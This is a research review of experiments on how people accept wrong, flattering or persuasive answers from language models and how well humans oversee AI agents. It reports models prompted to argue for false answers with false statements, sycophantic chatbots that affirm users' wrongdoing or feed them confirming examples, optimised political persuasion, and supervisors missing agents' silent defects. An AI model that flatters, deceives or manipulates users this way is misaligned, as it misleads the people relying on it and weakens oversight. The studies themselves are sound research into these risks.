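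The prevalence effect differs somewhat from complacency, because the labellers looked at every image. A careful user who reads every chatbot answer and doesn't especially trust the chatbot could still get worse at spotting its errors as they became rarer.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To test his prediction that a better machine can lower combined accuracy, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whether to interview each candidate based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the candidates' real mathematics scores. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

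Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was practically perfect, one that was about 85% accurate, one that was about 75% accurate, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They assessed four applications without AI and then eight with their assigned help, and learned after each decision whether it was right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they got no feedback. Dell'Acqua scored each decision as right or wrong, and also on a ten-point scale that took the recruiter's confidence into account, with confident mistakes scoring lowest.

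The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI help | Decisions that followed the AI | Right decisions | Ten-point score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
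| Practically perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI on both measures. On the ten-point scale, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the controls). In the share of correct decisions, the difference was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Every group with AI did better than the group without it, though the gain from the 85% AI was not statistically significant.

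Popular accounts have exaggerated this. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all", but the comparison with no AI is wrong.

The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% more time on each application than recruiters without AI, while the 85% AI made no significant difference. But the number of times they clicked to reveal information about a candidate, which Dell'Acqua used as his measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the two groups. According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the 75% AI also learned to work with it and improved. There is little sign of this in the scored applications, where their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the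 first half and 3.1 in the second.

Dell'Acqua reports no acceptance rates for wrong advice, but his figures imply them. A recruiter makes a right decision by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and agrees with the AI by following right advice or following wrong advice. Subtracting one from the other removes the cases of right advice:

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = e\,(1 - 2a)$$

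Here $e$ is the AI's error rate and $a$ is the share of those errors that people accepted. $a$ works out to about 48% for the 85%-accurate AI and about 5% for the 75%-accurate one. The more accurate AI would then have led to about seven accepted errors per 100 applications, and the less accurate one to about one.

This effect on trust is so large that it is probably not accurate. Someone who ignored the 75% accurate AI and was right 72% of the time would still agree with it in about 61% of cases, if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. The recruiters agreed with it in only 53%. Since people and algorithms tend to struggle with the same cases, one would expect agreement above 61%. The recruiters may have deliberately gone against the AI, or the measure of following it may be narrower than it appears. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the 5% figure is unreliable.

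Collins also objects that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have done much better by accepting every recommendation, so the obvious remedy is to remove the recruiters rather than to keep them attentive. This applies to the narrow task in the experiment, but many real decisions depend on information that the AI doesn't have. He also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They said that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers and that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

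An experiment can separate what people expect of a machine from what they have seen it do. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of expected rather than experienced reliability in simulated air traffic control. Dell'Acqua's recruiters got both a description of the AI and eight rounds of practice with it, so his results combine the effects of expectation and experience.

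HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent retrospective on the experiment, calls the results "clear and striking" but still cites the 2022 working paper and mentions no replication. The closest later test is probably Gegoff and colleagues' comparison of 65% and 90% reliable advice. The more reliable advice also made people faster and more trusting, but it had no clear overall effect on their acceptance of wrong advice. Together, the two experiments provide stronger evidence that a better machine leads people to spend less time on decisions than that it makes their decisions worse.

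### From alarms to chatbots

Complacency could be either weaker or stronger in ordinary chatbot use than in these experiments. The participants knew that catching failures was part of their job, and in several experiments they soon found out whether they had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about painkillers has no such job and may never learn that the answer was wrong. The experiments also lasted only minutes or hours. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has had much longer to become complacent, but also more chances to be embarrassed by a wrong answer.

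The way a machine presents its output matters too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. A chatbot can explain why six tablets is a reasonable dose, reassure the user and answer their objections, whereas a cockpit alarm is either on or off and Dell'Acqua's AI either recommended an interview or didn't.

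In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, people caught a smaller share of failures when the machine was more reliable. Trust would change the ranking only if this drop were larger for deference or persuasion than for plain factual errors. The experiments in this section can't test that, because none of the machines flattered people, argued back, or changed their advice to suit someone's opinion.

Manzey and colleagues distinguish between people who follow a machine's wrong advice because they don't look at the contradictory information, those who look without taking it in, and those who notice it but side with the machine anyway. A chatbot's confidence and arguments could strongly influence people who notice the contradiction. But in the earlier life-support studies, only a minority of people who had checked everything still followed the wrong diagnosis, so most of the mistakes came from not looking.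 If people accept a chatbot's errors for the same reason, growing trust may do little to change the ranking.

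## Experiments on people given wrong answers by language models

Several recent experiments gave people wrong answers from a language model and counted how often they accepted the answers. Most show how high the acceptance rate can be, but not whether it rises as models become more accurate.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person answering one question. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

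In the first experiment, 238 people could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and another 121 worked alone. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

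The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because many of these people would have been wrong anyway. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it got 31.5% right, a drop of about 14 percentage points. But they consulted it on 52.8% of those questions and followed it 79.8% of the time when they did, so they took a wrong answer from it on about 42% of them. On balance, only about a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced a right answer. The chatbot also raised accuracy to 71.0% on the questions where it was right. Although it was wrong half the time, people with access to it got about 51% right overall, slightly more than people without it.

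People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, with about 3.5 times the odds for each standard deviation increase in trust. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the questions, so people's ratings may partly reflect how they had just answered. Because the chatbot was wrong equally often for everyone, the experiments don't show whether people accept more errors from a more accurate model.

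Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. When the model gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones, and they spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to having chosen questions whose wrong answers seemed more plausible.

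Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that questions derived from common misconceptions accounted for a larger share of GPT-5.2's errors than of GPT-3.5's. If the errors that remain as models improve are increasingly ones that people would make themselves, people will accept a larger share of wrong answers even if nobody becomes more trusting.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per question. The time limit made people worse at the questions, but no more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes. They followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for people with no time limit.

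Payment and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each question whether they were right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
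| Right answers when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, which is what one would want from any safeguard. But the last two rows complicate this. Without payment or feedback, a wrong chatbot reduced accuracy by about 12 points compared with having no chatbot. With them, it reduced accuracy by about 19 points. Payment and feedback made people much better at answering by themselves, so a wrong answer from the chatbot had more right answers to displace. The acceptance rate fell while the damage relative to working alone grew. (Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

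Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which of the two measures helped. Payment might have made people try harder, and feedback would have shown them that the chatbot was often wrong.

### People who would have said "I don't know"

The people in these experiments had to give an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline to answer, and chose questions that the AI would get wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the AI was Step 3.5 Flash.

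When AI advice was available, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and average confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The effect appeared whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen.

If both percentages refer to all questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Of that 59-point increase, 41 points came from wrong answers replacing "I don't know" and only 18 from wrong answers replacing right ones. A study limited to people who abandon a correct belief would therefore miss most of the new errors.

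Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones raised "I don't know" answers to only 8% and accuracy to 16%. This reduced wrong answers to about 76%, still far above the 29% without AI.

This is evidence that plain factual errors can do a lot of harm even when the AI isn't deferring to the user, because someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform has no opinion for the AI to agree with.

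### Whether people accept more errors from a more accurate model

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closest to testing the popular worry about trust. They varied a language model's accuracy between groups of people and measured how often people accepted its false answers.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with an "advisor", which in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and let it make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

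The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, that conversation was about a question they had answered with little confidence, and the model was right about half the time. In the third, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model was always wrong.

| | Model had been right every time | Model had been right half the time | Model had been wrong every time |
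|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they accepted more answers from a model with a better record. In the first experiment, they accepted 96% of false answers from the model that had always been right and 71% from the one that had been right half the time. These percentages come from only 24 and 21 people. The third experiment is stronger evidence because it tested more people and every final answer was false. However, it compared a model that had always been right with one that had always been wrong, and real models don't differ that much.

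When people got no feedback, the model's record made no clear difference. They kept listening to a model that had been wrong four times in a row, because nobody told them it was wrong. This condition is closer to ordinary chatbot use, where people may never find out whether an answer about medicine or history was right.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust and lose it when they see errors, rather than gradually learning to trust a reliable model. However, in a fourth experiment, using GPT-5, a perfect record raised acceptance from 74% to 90% in one comparison, while another comparison gave only weak evidence of a rise. If they are right, better models could raise acceptance mainly by giving users fewer reasons to become suspicious.

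The first experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose that people who have seen no errors in their last four answers accept 96% of false answers, and everyone else accepts 71%. If a model is right 90% of the time, about 66% of users will have seen no errors in their last four. If it is right 97% of the time, about 89% will. The average acceptance rate for false answers then rises from about 87% to 93%, but the number of false answers accepted per 100 answers falls from 8.7 to 2.8. On these assumptions, users do trust the more accurate model more, but not nearly enough to cancel the gain in accuracy. The effect could be larger for someone who used the model for months and stopped checking altogether.

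It also isn't clear that trust explains the difference in acceptance. In the first experiment, people rated how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in a real situation. The average rating was 4.1 out of 7 for the model that had always been right and 3.9 for the one that had been right half the time, even though people accepted false answers from the two models at quite different rates.

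Telling people how accurate an AI is may partly substitute for feedback. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) varied the quality of an AI adviser between groups of people who were trying to detect lies. Those who were told its accuracy relied on it less and avoided the losses that poor advice would have caused. People's final accuracy generally rose with the AI's quality.

### Doctors and the debate over automation bias

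In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious cases with optional help from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model. Those who received flawed suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning.

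Both groups had AI, so the 14 points compare flawed advice with good advice, not with no advice. The two comparisons can give very different results. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy was nearly 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 14 points lower than with no chatbot.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan and colleagues argued that wrong information from any source has this effect. If so, calling the result automation bias is misleading, because a colleague or an out-of-date textbook might mislead a doctor just as easily.

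In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, some people talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, who received the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded people of 63% of the false answers it argued for, and the human advisers persuaded them of 33%. Wrong information from people also misleads, as Zwaan and colleagues say, but here GPT-5 misled people about twice as often.

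This could be because people defer to machines, or because the model argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and contained much more mathematics. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. These people were about as likely to be persuaded as those who correctly guessed that their adviser was human.

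The third experiment also suggests that people are persuaded more by a model's arguments than by its authority. Some people saw only one line, labelled as coming from the "LLM Assistant", that named the supposedly correct answer. They switched to the assistant's wrong answer on the final question 17% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had a conversation with the model.

There is also some evidence that people defer to machines. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which simply knowing that advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much, even when it conflicted with other information they had. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, a perfect record helped the model more than it helped human advisers. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, while the human advisers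 persuaded 51% and 45%. People may expect past performance to predict future performance better for a machine than for a person, or the human advisers may have explained even their right answers too poorly to get any credit for them.

Shaw and Nave think "automation bias" is too narrow a term because their participants often stopped reasoning altogether instead of making a specific error in response to a machine. But they acknowledge that accepting an AI's answer can also be sensible, as it would have been for Almog's freelancers. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong.

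Why people accept the errors matters more than the dispute over the name. If people accept an answer because a machine gave it, they should accept more false statements as their trust grows, whether the statements are plain or elaborate. If the argument persuades them instead, more persuasive models could do more harm per error even if trust stayed the same. Jones and colleagues' results give more support to the second explanation, but their model was trying to persuade people, which an ordinary chatbot usually isn't.

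### Confidence and explanations

Koch also describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which 301 people judged answers from language models. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. A chatbot that justifies "six tablets" in four paragraphs may therefore seem more reliable than one that gives only the number, even if the paragraphs contain no useful evidence.

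In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch cites, people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. An overconfident AI could therefore make people less careful about later questions, including ones they don't ask it.

One obvious remedy is to show users a well-calibrated probability, but people may not use it as its designers expect. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with predictions about rain and loan repayments from a simple neural network, not a language model. Calibrating the probabilities did not change how much people said they trusted the system. People's decisions followed its predictions most closely when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated probabilities for the way people perceive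 them. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, so the adjustment might display an 80% chance as 90%. Exaggerating the probability this way could be useful when the forecast is good, but it would also make people more likely to follow a bad one.

Explaining an AI's alternative answers helps people mainly when the AI is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for 191 questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which was not statistically significant.

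People may not know enough to catch most of the errors. The model got 31.1% of Xu and colleagues' full set of questions wrong. People working alone correctly answered less than a third of the questions the model missed, or 8.9% of the full set. Even someone who judged every answer independently would have let most of the errors through, unless they could look the answers up.

### Confidence among people who check an agent's work

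Checking is harder when an AI agent does a whole task instead of answering one question. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people supervising a coding agent failed to resolve 43 of 71 silent defects, which are defects that the automatic checks didn't reveal. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they had resolved the defect or not (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round).

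The time people spent on a task was a much better guide to whether they resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved it and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, although some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it. They also rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded. They seem to have had some idea of how carefully they had checked, but to have remained confident even when they hadn't checked much.

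Beginner Python programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced ones resolved 57%, but the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. After the first round, participants saw how their first three programs had performed, and the share of defects resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Practice may explain some of that increase.

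*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made while searching the web. The 12 participants found errors faster with the display, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier test of other designs, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve people are too few to rule out an improvement in accuracy, but the result is a reason not to judge a display by how confident its users feel.

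Warnings alone don't seem to be enough. Jones and colleagues told everyone who discussed the questions in their first experiment that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. The instructions in *Looks Fine to Me* explained that the automatic checks didn't guarantee a correct program. People still accepted many errors in both experiments. However, neither experiment had a group without the warning, so the warnings may have kept people from accepting more errors.

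### Quiz teams that were rarely misled

The best evidence that people can use AI well comes from *AI, Take the Wheel*. In the study, 23 experienced players competed in a trivia tournament on teams that each had two AI teammates. On the questions used to study advice, the humans on each team first agreed on an answer. They then saw the AIs' answers, explanations and stated confidence before making a final choice.

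When a team began with a right answer, it switched to a wrong one from an AI only 1.7% of the time. Teams missed useful help more often, at 3.9%. They got 81.7% of the final answers right, up from 42.8% before they saw the AIs' suggestions. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams went from choosing the right one 27% of the time to 75% over the tournament.

The 1.7% and Shaw and Nave's 80% count different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 1.7% covers only cases where the team already had the right answer, and so comes to about 0.7% of all decisions. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in its answer. It then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases, or roughly 13% of all decisions. The teams therefore accepted far more AI errors when they were unsure than when they began with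 the right answer.

Accepting those answers was still sensible, because an AI's guess was usually better than no answer and the team faced no extra penalty for a wrong final answer. For questions about medicines, a wrong answer can be much worse than admitting ignorance.

People in the tournament also had advantages that few chatbot users have. They were experts, committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, could discuss it with teammates, and saw the AIs succeed and fail. By contrast, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people using a language model to research products tended to accept the first answer they got, even on tasks where accuracy was low. But when both AIs in the tournament gave the same wrong answer, the rate at which even the quiz teams abandoned a right answer rose above 10%.

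### An experiment that could compare the failures

None of these experiments shows whether trust raises acceptance more for one failure than for another. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment combined a factual error with a confident tone. Jones and colleagues' model tried to persuade people throughout, and when it argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. It always disagreed with the participant on the final question, which measured the effect of its record, so that question did not test deference.

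A better experiment would randomly assign people to a model that was right either 80% or 97% of the time, and let them use it for several weeks with the patchy feedback people get in ordinary life. Everyone outside a comparison group would then receive the same false answers, such as that the limit for a painkiller is six tablets. Some people would have read a note beforehand suggesting that six was correct, so the model's answer would match their belief. Others would have no prior belief. The model would state the answer either tentatively or with certainty, and with or without a one-sided argument. The comparison group would receive the right answer, to show how many people the wrong one had misled.

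The experimenters would record trust, whether people opened the leaflet, and which answer they acted on. For deference and plain factual errors, the result that matters is

$$\frac{a_{d,97}\,/\,a_{d,80}}{a_{f,97}\,/\,a_{f,80}}$$

where $a_d$ and $a_f$ are again the acceptance rates for deference and plain factual errors, and the numbers are the accuracy of the model that people had used. A result above 1 would mean that experience with the better model shifts the ranking towards deference, and a result of 1 that it leaves the ranking alone.

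The experiment would need about 2,600 people, 650 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that acceptance increased by ten percentage points more for one failure than for the other. This assumes each person is given one wrong answer. Jones and colleagues' comparison of 96% with 71% used 45 people in total.

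## Experiments on flattery and persuasion by chatbots

The wrong answers in the experiments so far were false statements, which a more accurate model would make less often. Flattery and persuasion can do harm without false statements. A chatbot can assure someone that they were right to walk out of a family dinner, or give five facts for a policy and leave out the five against it. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in either reply, so greater accuracy may not protect people from such replies.

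### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed actions users said they had taken 49% more often, on average, than people did. (The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gave 50%.) The news site The Decoder describes a user who had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

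The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase, averaged over three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. Another set consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. In the third set, which contained statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal behaviour, the models endorsed 47% of the actions.

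The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it seems. The models had to reply with only a verdict, and a coin toss would have sided with the author about as often. The requests for advice are stronger evidence because the models clearly tended to side with the user. However, that comparison counts only replies that plainly endorsed or rejected the action, or 885 of 3,027 for a typical model.

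Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined being the one at fault in a quarrel from Reddit and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower people's ratings were after being backed than after being told they were wrong, on scales of about seven points.

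| Rating | Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's style | Imagined quarrel, varying its supposed author | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

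People also wrote to the person they had quarrelled with. Among those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. One reason may be that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

These differences are between flattery and disapproval, not a balanced answer. In the live chats, one version of the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever had happened. Some users had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving version misled them. Some of the gap in trust may also exist because people disliked a chatbot that condemned them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

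Knowing more facts would not obviously help a model here. It can look up the maximum dose of a painkiller, but not whether someone owes their sister an apology.

### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can keep people from discovering a fact by showing them only true examples. Batista and Griffiths explain how in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user tries to work out a rule from examples and revises their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

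The user first sees some data $d_0$ and assigns each possible rule $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. They pick a guess $h^*$, with likelier rules picked more often, and tell the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and draws its next example from the real world. As such examples accumulate, the user's belief settles on the rule that best matches reality. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example $d$ that fits the guess, and the user mistakes it for independent evidence. Averaged over all the guesses and examples that might occur, the user's new belief in any rule $h$ is

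$$\sum_{d}\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)\;=\;p(h\mid d_0)$$

The fraction is the user's updated belief after seeing $d$, and the sum over $h^*$ is how often the chatbot produces $d$. That sum equals the denominator of the fraction, so the two cancel, and the conversation leaves the average belief unchanged. But each user sees one example after another that fits their guess, and grows more certain of it.

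A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose the true rule is "any even numbers" and the only alternative is "even numbers that go up by two". After seeing 2-4-6, users think the two rules are equally likely. If one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two, a sequence like 8-10-12 is ten times as probable under the narrow rule as under the true one. A user who guesses the narrow rule and sees 8-10-12 becomes 91% sure of it, and a second such example makes them 99% sure.

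Of 100 users, 50 guess the narrow rule and become 91% sure of it after one example. The other 50 guess the true rule, so the chatbot shows them any even numbers. For 45 of them, the example rules out the narrow rule, but the other five happen to see a sequence that goes up by two and become 91% sure of the wrong rule. The average belief in the wrong rule is still 50%. An unbiased chatbot would also give only true examples, but only ten of the 100 users would see a sequence that goes up by two, and the average belief in the wrong rule would drop to 9%.

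Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, using the same rule and GPT-5.1. Everyone started with the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and stated how confident they were. The chatbot's method of choosing the later sequences varied by group.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
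| Gave even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the user's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Gave even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People found the rule five times as often with random examples as with the ordinary chatbot. Most people given random examples still failed, but they seem to have realised they had not found it. Nearly everyone who used the ordinary chatbot failed, and their confidence rose.

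The most direct test of sycophancy compares examples that fitted the guess with examples that contradicted it. The difference in discovery between these two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in confidence was large and clear. People in the random group were the most likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the group whose examples fitted the guess). This may have made random examples look somewhat better than they were, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

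Explicit praise did not lead to worse results than the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, so the choice of examples, rather than the compliments, may have caused most of the harm. If so, a company could remove compliments such as "great question!" from its chatbot without fixing the problem. However, these results come from number puzzles and may not apply to beliefs about medicine or politics, where people have more at stake and stronger opinions to begin with.

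### Flattery that people notice

Flattery does not always raise trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half were given ordinary ChatGPT, and half were given a version that Carro had instructed to agree with whatever they said. They could choose whether to use the chatbot after the first question. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 (94%) used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the agreeable version.

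Even the 58% is hard to interpret, because following a chatbot that agrees with you means keeping your own answer. Sixteen of the 29 never learned the right answers, yet 15 of those 16 said the chatbot was unreliable and inaccurate. They had lost trust in it but, by Carro's measure, still relied on it. Most of them said they distrusted the chatbot because it kept agreeing with them. Carro acknowledges that the flattery was highly exaggerated, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that flatters more skillfully.

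*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), which Yuan Sun and Ting Wang presented at a conference in April 2026, separates the two ingredients. Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept giving both sides. Each version was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. People rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

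| | Shifted towards the user's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When a chatbot agreed with users and complimented them, its agreement seemed fake, but agreement in a neutral tone seemed more genuine than a balanced answer. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun warns that this makes the subtler influence much harder to detect.

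The evidence about trust is less direct, because Sun and Wang estimated how much the chatbot's behaviour affected trust through impressions such as authenticity, and such estimates can't establish that the impressions caused the trust. People also rated the complimentary versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). The conversations didn't change people's attitudes to self-driving cars overall.

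Carro's participants asked about facts and wanted to know whether they were right, so a chatbot that always agreed was plainly useless to them. Cheng and colleagues' participants asked about their own behaviour, and many may have mistaken approval for an impartial opinion, since they often described the affirming model as "objective" or "fair". People may therefore lose trust in a chatbot when they can recognise its flattery, but trust it more when they can't. If developers first remove the flattery that is easy to recognise, what remains will be the kind that people trust.

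### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. They also used AI models, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims that the chatbots made.

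A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training came with 1.59 more points of persuasion, or 1.83 points when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same post-training. They found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and Grok 3 by only 9.1, although Grok 3 probably took about 12 times as much computing power to train.

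Post-training mattered more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In one method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the person's mind the most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which could run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

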